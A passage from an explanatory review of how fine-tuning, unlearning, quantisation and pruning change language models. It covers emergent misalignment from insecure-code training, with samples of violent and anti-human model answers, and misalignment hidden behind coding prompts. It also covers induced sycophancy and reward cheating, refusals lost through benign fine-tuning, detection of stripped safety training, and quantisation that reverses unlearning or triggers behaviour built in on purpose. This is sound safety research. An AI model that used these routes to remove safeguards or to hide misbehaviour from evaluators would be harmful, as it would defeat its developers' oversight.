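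These percentages measure how many numbers the developer trains, not how much of the model changes. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so even a rank-1 adapter can alter all 16.8 million entries, though the change to each row must be a multiple of the same row of numbers. The developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another, or add *BA* to *W* permanently.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

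The best-known example of fine-tuning with unexpected effects comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes without warning the user. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese summary of the research, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none for the original model. These answers included harmful or violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity.

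Two controls suggest that neither programming practice nor fine-tuning in itself caused the misalignment. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment also largely disappeared when the researchers kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical in the original and security-course data, but the model appeared to be deceiving someone only in the original.

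The journal version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia reports that the study found the effect in several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

The 20 per cent figure depends heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley's team chose those eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

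### Which models show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They used a rank-32 adapter to train one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy on secure code for comparison. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another model scored the results from 0 to 10. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described hunting the person down with a gun.

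GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, which used different random seeds, and three more did so in one run. Larger models were affected more (correlation 0.67), but the models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that correlation.

Size may not be the only factor. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, only the versions specialised for programming developed the effect after training on insecure code.

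Other data can affect smaller models too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 data sets, using the same settings each time. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 items and left out any item from the same subject area as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated the shift as

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

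where *r* is how often the behaviour occurs. If a behaviour rises from 10 to 55 per cent, for example, it has covered half the distance to 100 per cent, and the shift is 0.5. The table gives averages over the data sets, with capability measured on three ordinary benchmarks.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Shift in dangerous content | Capability change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
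| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The same training moved one model more than halfway to the worst possible result and left another almost unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because of its unusual architecture. The adapter could alter the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, so another method of fine-tuning might affect it more. Ministral's lower capability may account for part of its high score. Each combination of model and data set had only one training run, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds.

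Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. Both studies also found that training on insecure code has little effect on smaller models' answers to the usual questions. Averaged over the eight models, it produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, which those questions did not detect. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

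### Why narrow training spreads

A common explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious character, which then answers other questions badly too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found activation patterns that correspond to such characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed how misaligned the model was. The misalignment also arose in reinforcement learning and in models with no safety training, so it can't be only a failure of safety training.

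*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides stronger causal evidence. Before fine-tuning a model, the researchers identified a small set of activation patterns in it. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 per cent.

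It is less clear which training data strengthens these patterns. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced them to web stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. So the form of the data matters as well as its subject, perhaps because the pairs train how the model itself answers rather than its ability to describe villains.

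### Stopping early, mixing and reversing

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models often learn the narrow task before they become misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. Each test had only 720 completions, however, so it could have missed a small effect. Early stopping did not work when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models tested did worse on the sentence completions, on average when they had learned only 39 per cent of the task. Some of these completions concerned human safety, so they overlapped with the training.

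Mixing harmless data into the training set is a common precaution that can hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful and harmless conversations. Both models then seemed aligned in standard tests, even when a high proportion of the data was insecure code. But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned coding, and did so more often when the training data had contained more insecure code.

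Evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse also needs careful interpretation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a little benign training can undo it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause misalignment. The misalignment seemed to disappear after 40 safe examples and not to return. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

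### Harmless training can weaken refusals

A model with emergent misalignment gives bad answers to ordinary questions, whereas a model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. One can happen without the other. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models showed no strong change on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could remove the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary instruction data also weakened refusals, though less severely. Later studies found the same in newer models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 result in which benign fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51 per cent in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct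 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made both substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes large drops in refusals as common when models are adapted to a specialist field.

Screening the data for harmful content won't prevent this loss of refusals, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) observes, because a mathematics problem contains nothing for a toxicity filter to catch. One plausible reason for the loss is that every request in such data receives a helpful answer, so the training never rewards refusing.

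Protecting refusals may make a model worse at its task. RefusalGuard restricts fine-tuning to reduce how much it disturbs the model's refusal patterns. In one test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.5 per cent on GSM8K after training with RefusalGuard and 72.5 per cent after ordinary LoRA training.

Fine-tuning does not always weaken safety. For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. The average shift across the eight behaviours, which included answering dangerous requests, was close to zero. They used a low learning rate and made only one pass through the data. These settings, the data or the tests could explain the difference from the GSM8K result, since no experiment changed them one at a time.

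### The amount of training is a poor guide

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider using the cost, compute, data or size of an update to predict how much a model's behaviour will change. They accept that each method would need its own experiments, and they doubt anyone will soon be able to guarantee limits on the change in advance.

Similar fine-tuning can have very different effects. Betley's team got opposite results from nearly the same code by changing its stated purpose. Domingues and colleagues gave eight models the same training and got average shifts from 0.001 to 0.565. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1 twice, changing only the random seed, and its misalignment score was 3.06 points above that of a copy trained on secure code in one run and 4.42 points above in the other. When they retrained GPT-4o at 3 per cent of the default learning rate, the misalignment gap fell from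 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task.

Very little data can be enough to change a model's tendencies. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training on about 20 examples, repeated ten times, made models of 7 to 20 billion parameters sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree with the user). Training models to cheat to earn a reward took about 1,000 examples, repeated five times, in the same paper.

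More training tends to produce a larger change within a single run, as the early-stopping results show. But the amount of training is not a reliable way to rank changes to different models or changes made with different data. Afdideh and colleagues relay a similar concern about legal thresholds based on compute, which may miss changes that use little compute but have large effects.

### Unlearning

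Unlearning uses further training to make a model lose something, such as private information or knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The developer assembles a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. A simple version minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where both losses measure how badly the model predicts the text. The minus sign makes training increase the loss on the forget set, and *λ* sets how strongly. The retain set should include closely related material, such as ordinary biology, because knowledge of related subjects is most likely to disappear by accident.

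In this simple version, the loss on the forget set can rise without limit, so training may keep damaging the model long after it stops giving the unwanted answers. Other methods therefore train towards a fixed goal, such as a refusal or meaningless activations for texts on the forgotten subject.

A wrong answer or a refusal after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The early layers may still work out the right answer while a change in later layers keeps the model from giving it, and a small further change could then bring the answer back. The natural standard for removal is a model that never saw the forget set (the data to be unlearned). If the unlearned model needs as much training as that model to learn the material, the knowledge was probably gone, but if it learns much faster, some of the knowledge was still in the weights.

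In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) briefly retrained unlearned models on some of the facts targeted for removal, then asked about other targeted facts that could not be inferred from them. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. The retraining had not supplied the answers, so the weights must have kept much of the information. Storing the weights at lower precision can also bring unlearned knowledge back without further training.

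Filtering the original training data prevents a model from learning the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. The researchers measured this as more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after training, and found no loss of unrelated abilities.

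Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair a model that already exists. It also controls only what the weights contain. The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt included it, so a search tool could restore some of the lost capability.

### Is adding a skill harder than removing one?

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that adding skills or knowledge is much harder than removing them, and that predictions of behavioural change should consider whether a change adds or removes them. They offer no data for this. The claim is right about accidental damage, since training on bad answers lowered Ministral-3-14B's general capability by almost seven points. *Deep Ignorance* also supports the claim that adding knowledge is hard, because teaching a model knowledge it never had took a great deal of training.

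The claim is wrong about deliberate removal, at least with the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. Stopping a model from giving an answer is much easier than removing the knowledge behind it. Restoring suppressed knowledge can therefore take far less training than adding it for the first time, even though both look like a new capability in a test.

The asymmetry is also weak for tendencies. Twenty examples can add sycophancy and ten can remove refusals, and Rao and colleagues moved the same model into misalignment, out of it and back again. Some skills, such as Toolformer's use of tools, take very little extra training to add because the model already has most of what it needs. The amount of training needed therefore depends less on whether a change adds or removes something than on whether the weights already contain the knowledge or skill.

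### Detecting altered safety training

The person who uploaded a model may have removed its refusals without saying so. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) proposes a tool that checks for this in the model's internal activations instead of its answers. The tool uses 16 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. It finds the direction in the activations that best separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, then measures the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Safety training usually increases this distance, and a model passes if the value is above 3.5.

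Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, measured how often each of 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters complied with 20 harmful requests.

| Type of model | Number | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned versions | 7 | 1.39 to 8.37 | 5 to 95% |
| Base models without safety training | 2 | 0.48 and 0.69 | 88% and 75% |
| Versions with refusal edited out of the weights | 2 | 3.33 and 4.54 | 93% and 100% |
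| "Uncensored" fine-tuned versions | 3 | 1.32, 1.38 and 5.45 | 95%, 82% and 97% |

The test flagged six of the eight models that complied with at least 75 per cent of the requests, and none of the other six. One flagged model was an official version of Mistral 7B, which complied with 95 per cent. But Messenger had chosen the thresholds using the same 14 models. When he left out each model in turn and set the thresholds using the other 13, the tool put the left-out model in the expected category in 10 of 14 cases.

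The measurements are also imprecise. With only 16 pairs of requests, 62 per cent of the confidence intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. The highest separation, 8.37, was above its own confidence interval of 3.64 to 7.95, because the tool picks the direction that scores best on those 16 pairs.

A second test compares a model's separating direction with that of a trusted original. Messenger credits it with catching the edited Gemma model, which had passed the first test with a separation of 4.54. But at the layer with the clearest separation, the two directions had a similarity of 0.83, above his stated minimum of 0.8, and the separation had fallen by about 15 per cent, under his limit of 20 per cent. The model fails only at some other layers, where the similarity drops as low as 0.70.

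Neither test detected one of the uncensored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Its separation was 5.45, close to the original's 5.67, and the direction was largely unchanged, but the model complied with nearly every harmful request. Messenger suspects that its training altered only the final stages of the calculation, but did not confirm this. He recommends the tool as a first check that takes 10 to 40 seconds, before testing how the model answers. The tool does not measure deception or bias, so it was not designed to detect emergent misalignment.

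## Do quantisation and pruning do more than make a model slightly worse?

Developers usually quantise or prune a model to make it cheaper to run, and hope that its behaviour will stay the same. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes some weights. Both can change many of a model's answers even when its average benchmark score stays steady, and quantisation sometimes restores knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that both "most likely degrade model performance", which is usually right for average scores but leaves out these other changes.

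### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Quantisation, unlike lossless compression, discards information that no software can restore from the smaller file. People often mistake it for a storage change because it shrinks the file and leaves the model's name and architecture alone. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that storing the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model in 4 bits cuts its size from about 28 GB to about 10 GB and makes it 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast when it handles one request at a time.

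In the simplest method, a group of weights shares a step size, Δ. The software divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give the formula for *N* bits as

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

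Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.91 and 0.07. With 4 bits, the step is 0.91/7 = 0.13.

| Original weight | Weight divided by 0.13 | Stored number | Weight the model now uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.13 |
| −0.53 | −4.08 | −4 | −0.52 |
| 0.91 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.91 |
| 0.07 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.13 |

The first and last weights are now identical, and the last has nearly doubled. If all four inputs are 1, rounding changes the weighted sum from 0.57 to 0.65. With 8 bits, the step would be only 0.0072, the weights would become 0.122, −0.530, 0.91 and 0.072, and the sum would be 0.573.

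The largest weight sets the step for its whole group. If it were 9.1 instead of 0.91, the 4-bit step would be 1.3 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Software quantises weights in small groups, often of 128, so that an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the others in its group.

Quantisation is a weight change for the same reason as the routine rounding from 32 to 16 bits, but the steps are much coarser.

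### Activations, calibration and training

Weight-only quantisation rounds the weights but keeps the activations, the intermediate values of the calculation, in 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, this format is called W4A16. The chip expands each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying, so most of the gain comes from reading less data from memory. A W8A8 method rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, which lets the chip use faster low-precision arithmetic. Rounding the activations adds a second source of error, which varies with the input.

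Two 8-bit versions of a model can therefore behave quite differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2024) compared six quantisation methods on chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. An 8-bit weight-only method changed almost no answers. SmoothQuant, a W8A8 method, changed 36.4 per cent of the answers that Yi-34B had originally got right on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while another W8A8 method changed only 1.6 per cent. A difference that large suggests that SmoothQuant, or the way the researchers ran it, suited Yi-34B badly.

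Rounding each weight to the nearest step requires no data. More advanced methods run calibration text through the model to find which rounding errors matter. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in turn, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. In the example above, rounding 0.07 up to 0.13 adds 0.06. If the inputs to all four weights usually rise and fall together, GPTQ could lower the 0.12 to 0.06 so that it rounds to zero. The four weights would then add up to 0.52, which is closer to the original 0.57 than the 0.65 from simple rounding. AWQ uses the calibration text to identify weights that are multiplied by large activations, then rescales them so that rounding distorts them less.

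Calibration text is often general, such as Wikipedia articles. These methods keep errors small on that kind of text, but errors may be larger in programming, other languages or refusals of harmful requests if the calibration text contains few examples of them.

Quantisation-aware training trains the model to adapt to the rounding. The software uses rounded weights to compute outputs but keeps finer copies, which the training steps adjust. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the software computes the gradient as if it had not rounded. Because this method combines quantisation with fine-tuning, it can have the side effects of both.

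Some developers train a model in low precision and release only that version. Such a model has no higher-precision original, so there is no loss from quantisation to measure, though a tester can still compare it with other models.

### What 8 bits and 4 bits cost

Large comparisons find that 8-bit models score almost the same as their 16-bit originals. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On standard academic benchmarks, the 8-bit versions kept an average of 99.75 per cent of the original score, and versions with 4-bit weights kept 99.36 per cent. The losses were somewhat larger on harder tests. On the harder tests where the original scored above 40 per cent, the 8-bit integer versions kept at least 97.8 per cent of its score, with the lowest result on a harder version of MMLU.

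*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* combined results from several sources. The 8-bit versions of five models stayed within 0.77 points of the originals on MMLU. The 4-bit versions of three models lost between 0.43 and 1.43 points on MMLU, but up to about 4 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Chance also affects these scores. The 4-bit model that lost about 4 points on GSM8K gained 6.1 points on a different test, although rounding had given it no new skill.

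Multi-step reasoning may suffer more because errors have more chances to affect the answer. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a finding that quantised and original models disagree most about the next token at points where many continuations are plausible. A long solution passes through many such points, whereas a multiple-choice question usually requires only one choice.

Average scores on multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence about open-ended writing. Dutta and colleagues tested models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had GPT-4 mark the answers out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 in 16 bits, and all six quantised versions scored lower, between 6.80 and 7.23. The losses were greater on the second part of each question. But some quantised versions of smaller models scored higher than their originals, by as much as 0.35 for Llama-2-13B. The researchers attribute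 those gains to noise in GPT-4's marking, which must also affect the losses.

They also read the 70-billion-parameter model's answers themselves. The 4-bit version left out a sentence it had been asked to begin a story with. Both the 8-bit and 4-bit versions gave the wrong radius when asked how slowing down would affect a satellite's orbit, and justified it with incorrect physics. The team picked these examples from about 30 answers with similar problems, so the examples show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. This model is also old, and its 8-bit version had rounded activations.

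A more recent experiment suggests that 8-bit text is hard to tell from 16-bit text, while 4-bit text is recognisable in a direct comparison. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, trained models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to judge answers from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of themselves. Given one answer from each version, the trained models identified the 4-bit answer more than 85 per cent of the time, but the 16-bit and 8-bit answers less than half the time. Given a single answer, they did little better than guessing. The researchers excluded questions where all three versions gave the same text, so the results apply only to questions where at least one answer differed.

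A reader could therefore notice a difference when comparing the two versions but have no reason to suspect anything when seeing only the 4-bit one. Izawa and colleagues found that models gave unreliable answers when asked whether they had been quantised, even though a simple classifier could identify their precision from activations in the early and middle layers with nearly 100 per cent accuracy.

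Evidence from one kind of use may not apply to another. The Llama 3.1 comparison included a long-context test, but the researchers lacked the resources to run it on the largest model. Someone who plans to use a 4-bit model on long documents or in Thai should test it on those tasks, because it could do well on average in short English tests and still be much worse than the original model at those tasks.

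### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Dutta and colleagues introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count as flips.

Across seven tasks, the six quantisation methods changed average accuracy by at most 2 points. All except the 8-bit weight-only method produced many flips, up to 13.6 per cent. Larger models usually had fewer, though 4-bit versions of Llama-2-70B still had 3 to 8 per cent. Flips were more common on harder tasks. Two of the methods flipped 12 to 30 per cent of results on GSM8K, compared with 2 to 4 per cent on trivia questions.

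Rounding repairs nearly as many answers as it breaks, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one right option to change to. This is because wrong answers change more often. When Llama-2-70B answered an MMLU question correctly, the probability of its first choice exceeded that of its second by 0.76 on average. When it answered incorrectly, the average gap was only 0.43, and rounding is more likely to change an answer when the gap is small.

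For example, one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0 per cent of the original's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, the model would gain 18. Accuracy would then fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers would have switched between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third of the changed wrong answers tended to become right, so the fall would be smaller.

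Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. It depends on the average logarithm of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text, so increases for some tokens can offset decreases for others. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance between the original and compressed models as well as the ability of each. KL divergence, one such measure, compares their full probability distributions and is zero only when they match. On MMLU, KL divergence and flips ranked the compressed models in almost the same order (correlation 0.98).

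Later work has linked flips more closely to the output distribution. Almeida Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals, according to *One Model, Two Precisions* and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026). The share of top answers that changed was close to the average total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. For example, if the original gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the copy gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the total variation is 0.1. *One Model, Two Precisions* also cites a study by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit GPTQ reduced models' confidence in the correct answer, mainly where that confidence was already low.

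Restarts and changes of engine or batch cause some flips even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips in excess of this baseline. This gives a better estimate of quantisation's own effect, especially at 8 bits, where the number of flips may be close to the baseline.

Dutta and colleagues accept that flips are only a warning. Equal accuracy may be enough if a company uses a model for a task much like the benchmark and cares only about the share of right answers. Flips matter more when other software or people rely on particular answers. Under the capability-profile standard that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer, the model would count as unchanged in both cases.

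### Removing weights altogether

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes them from the network. The simplest version removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes. Pruning half of the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.91 and 0.07 this way removes 0.12 and 0.07. But a small weight can strongly affect the output if its input is usually large. Wanda, a common method, therefore multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input on calibration text. If the typical inputs to the four weights are 1, 0.5, 1 and 10, the scores are 0.12, 0.27, 0.91 and 0.70, so Wanda removes 0.12 and −0.53 and keeps 0.07.

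Removing single weights leaves zeros scattered through a matrix. Ordinary chips still multiply by these zeros, so the model may run no faster unless they follow a pattern that the hardware can use. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, attention heads or layers. This makes the matrices smaller or fewer, which speeds up the model on any chip, but it discards useful weights along with the useless ones. Developers often retrain a pruned model to recover lost performance. The retraining data then also affects the model's behaviour, and the retraining can have the same side effects as other fine-tuning.

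Benchmark accuracy can hide the effects of pruning as well. Dutta and colleagues removed increasing numbers of Llama-2-13B's final layers and measured its answers on MMLU. At first accuracy barely changed, but flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. Pruning with Wanda also produced steadily more flips while accuracy stayed nearly level. SliceGPT, which removes rows and columns, caused a considerable number of flips even when it removed few rows and columns. The team tested pruning on fewer models and tasks than they used for quantisation.

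These were all questions with right answers, so the results don't show what pruning does to refusals, which are worth testing separately. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, a weight that matters only for refusing them will get a low score, and pruning may remove it with little loss of accuracy. The two edited models in Messenger's test show that deliberately changing selected weights can remove refusals, but not how often ordinary pruning does so. Pruning could also make a model refuse more, or make its harmful answers too confused to be useful.

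### Quantisation can undo unlearning

The clearest evidence that quantisation can do more than lower a model's performance comes from models that have undergone unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then rounded the weights to 4 bits. They tested two unlearning methods, each alone and with two ways of protecting other knowledge. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats it as an example of what not to write.

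The table gives some of the results for the news articles. "Copying" measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the real text, and "knowledge" measures how closely its answers to questions about the articles match the correct ones. Lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Model | Copying, full precision | Copying, 4-bit | Knowledge, full precision | Knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
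| Original, before unlearning | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, protected | 14.1 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| NPO, protected | 16.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| Gradient ascent, unprotected | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After rounding, the two protected models scored almost the same as a 4-bit copy of the original. Their knowledge of other news also recovered, from 23.1 to 45.8 for protected gradient ascent, further evidence that rounding had largely reversed the unlearning. Unlearning by unprotected gradient ascent survived rounding only because it had destroyed the model's ability to answer anything. GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as simple rounding. At 8 bits, the scores stayed close to those at full precision.

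Overall, this study reports that models with protected knowledge retained 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. The second percentage seems to be relative to the 4-bit original, which had already lost some knowledge. For example, the paper reports that copying from the books rose from 13 to 89 per cent. The 89 per cent matches the ratio to the 4-bit original (75.6 divided by 85.3), while the ratio to the full-precision original is 76 per cent. Measured against the full-precision original throughout, the published copying and knowledge scores average about 23 per cent before rounding and 62 per cent after, which is still a large increase.

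Zhang and colleagues explain that quantisation can undo unlearning because unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging other knowledge. For example, if unlearning lowers a weight from 0.12 to 0.10, 4-bit quantisation with a step of 0.13 rounds both values to 0.13, which removes the change. 8-bit quantisation with a step of 0.0072 rounds them to 0.122 and 0.100, which keeps most of it. When 4-bit rounding removes the changes to most weights, the quantised unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantised original.

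Rounding does not erase every small change. Lowering a weight from 0.07 to 0.06 moves it past the midpoint between two steps, so its rounded value falls from 0.13 to zero. The size of the updates may therefore not be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues propose that unlearning often makes forgetting depend on a very exact combination of weights, so almost any small disturbance would weaken it, while the model's other knowledge is more robust. The two explanations are compatible. The training algorithm also matters. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) found that forgetting survived 4-bit GPTQ less well with Sophia, a more sophisticated algorithm, than with Adam, the standard one.

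### How general is the effect?

Whether rounding restores unlearned knowledge depends on what the model has to forget and how. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also found that 4-bit rounding raised the knowledge score from 2.1 to 30.3 for a model made to forget the Harry Potter books with NPO, an unlearning method. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, accuracy stayed at 28 per cent after rounding, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But NPO had also damaged the model's ability to write coherent answers to those questions. Rounding didn't repair general knowledge either, which suggests that this unlearning had moved the weights too far for rounding to undo.

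In the same study, a model treated with another unlearning method, RMU, appeared to forget more of the books after quantisation, as its score on them fell from 24.4 to 8.2. But its score on material it should have kept also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the quantised model had probably just become worse at answering questions.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) analysed about 400 models trained to forget facts about made-up authors. It found no general rise in how closely their answers matched the forgotten facts after 4-bit quantisation, but tests of whether a given text had been in the training data were much less stable. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) examined 150 such models and found that some knowledge scores fell after quantisation in many of them.

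Khan and Sohel (2026) report in *DurableUn* that 4-bit rounding also restored forgotten answers when they applied it to LoRA adapters, but not when they merged the adapters into a 4-bit model. Their evidence is weaker because even models that had never forgotten the material scored zero after simulated 8-bit rounding, which suggests that the rounding broke the models.

Developers can make unlearning more robust to rounding, but this often makes the model worse in other ways. Zhang and colleagues used larger training steps, but only on the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. In one case, this cut the amount of copying from the books, measured after rounding, from 75.6 to 16.4. In another, it reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. Wang and colleagues simulated the rounding on sensitive weights during unlearning. With gradient ascent and one method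 of protecting other knowledge, this lowered knowledge of the news articles after 4-bit rounding from 50.1 to 28.3, but the protected knowledge also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger changes in selected layers and measures how many of them are at least half a rounding step in size. *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also report forgetting that largely survives 4-bit rounding, though *KUDA*'s method lost some of the model's general ability.

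Quantisation matters for safety because a user can quantise a downloaded model with standard software, without training data or special prompts. A developer who tests only the full-precision version may wrongly conclude that dangerous or private information is inaccessible. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and differently once quantised.

### When "slight degradation" is a fair summary

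"Slightly worse" is a fair description of 8-bit weight-only quantisation, and may even overstate the change. It also fits the average scores of many 4-bit models, particularly large ones on short and fairly easy tests. It fits less well for difficult mathematics or open-ended writing, where losses can be several times larger, and it doesn't indicate how many individual answers have changed. The effect of pruning also depends on how much is removed, and a steady score after removing a few layers is poor evidence that the model still behaves the same.

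"Slightly worse" is the wrong description when the behaviour that matters depends on small changes made late in training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, some models recalled more after four-bit rounding, both of what they had been trained to forget and of what they were meant to keep. That would look like an improvement on a capability test, even though rounding had undone the one change the developer wanted.

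## Which changes fit more than one group?

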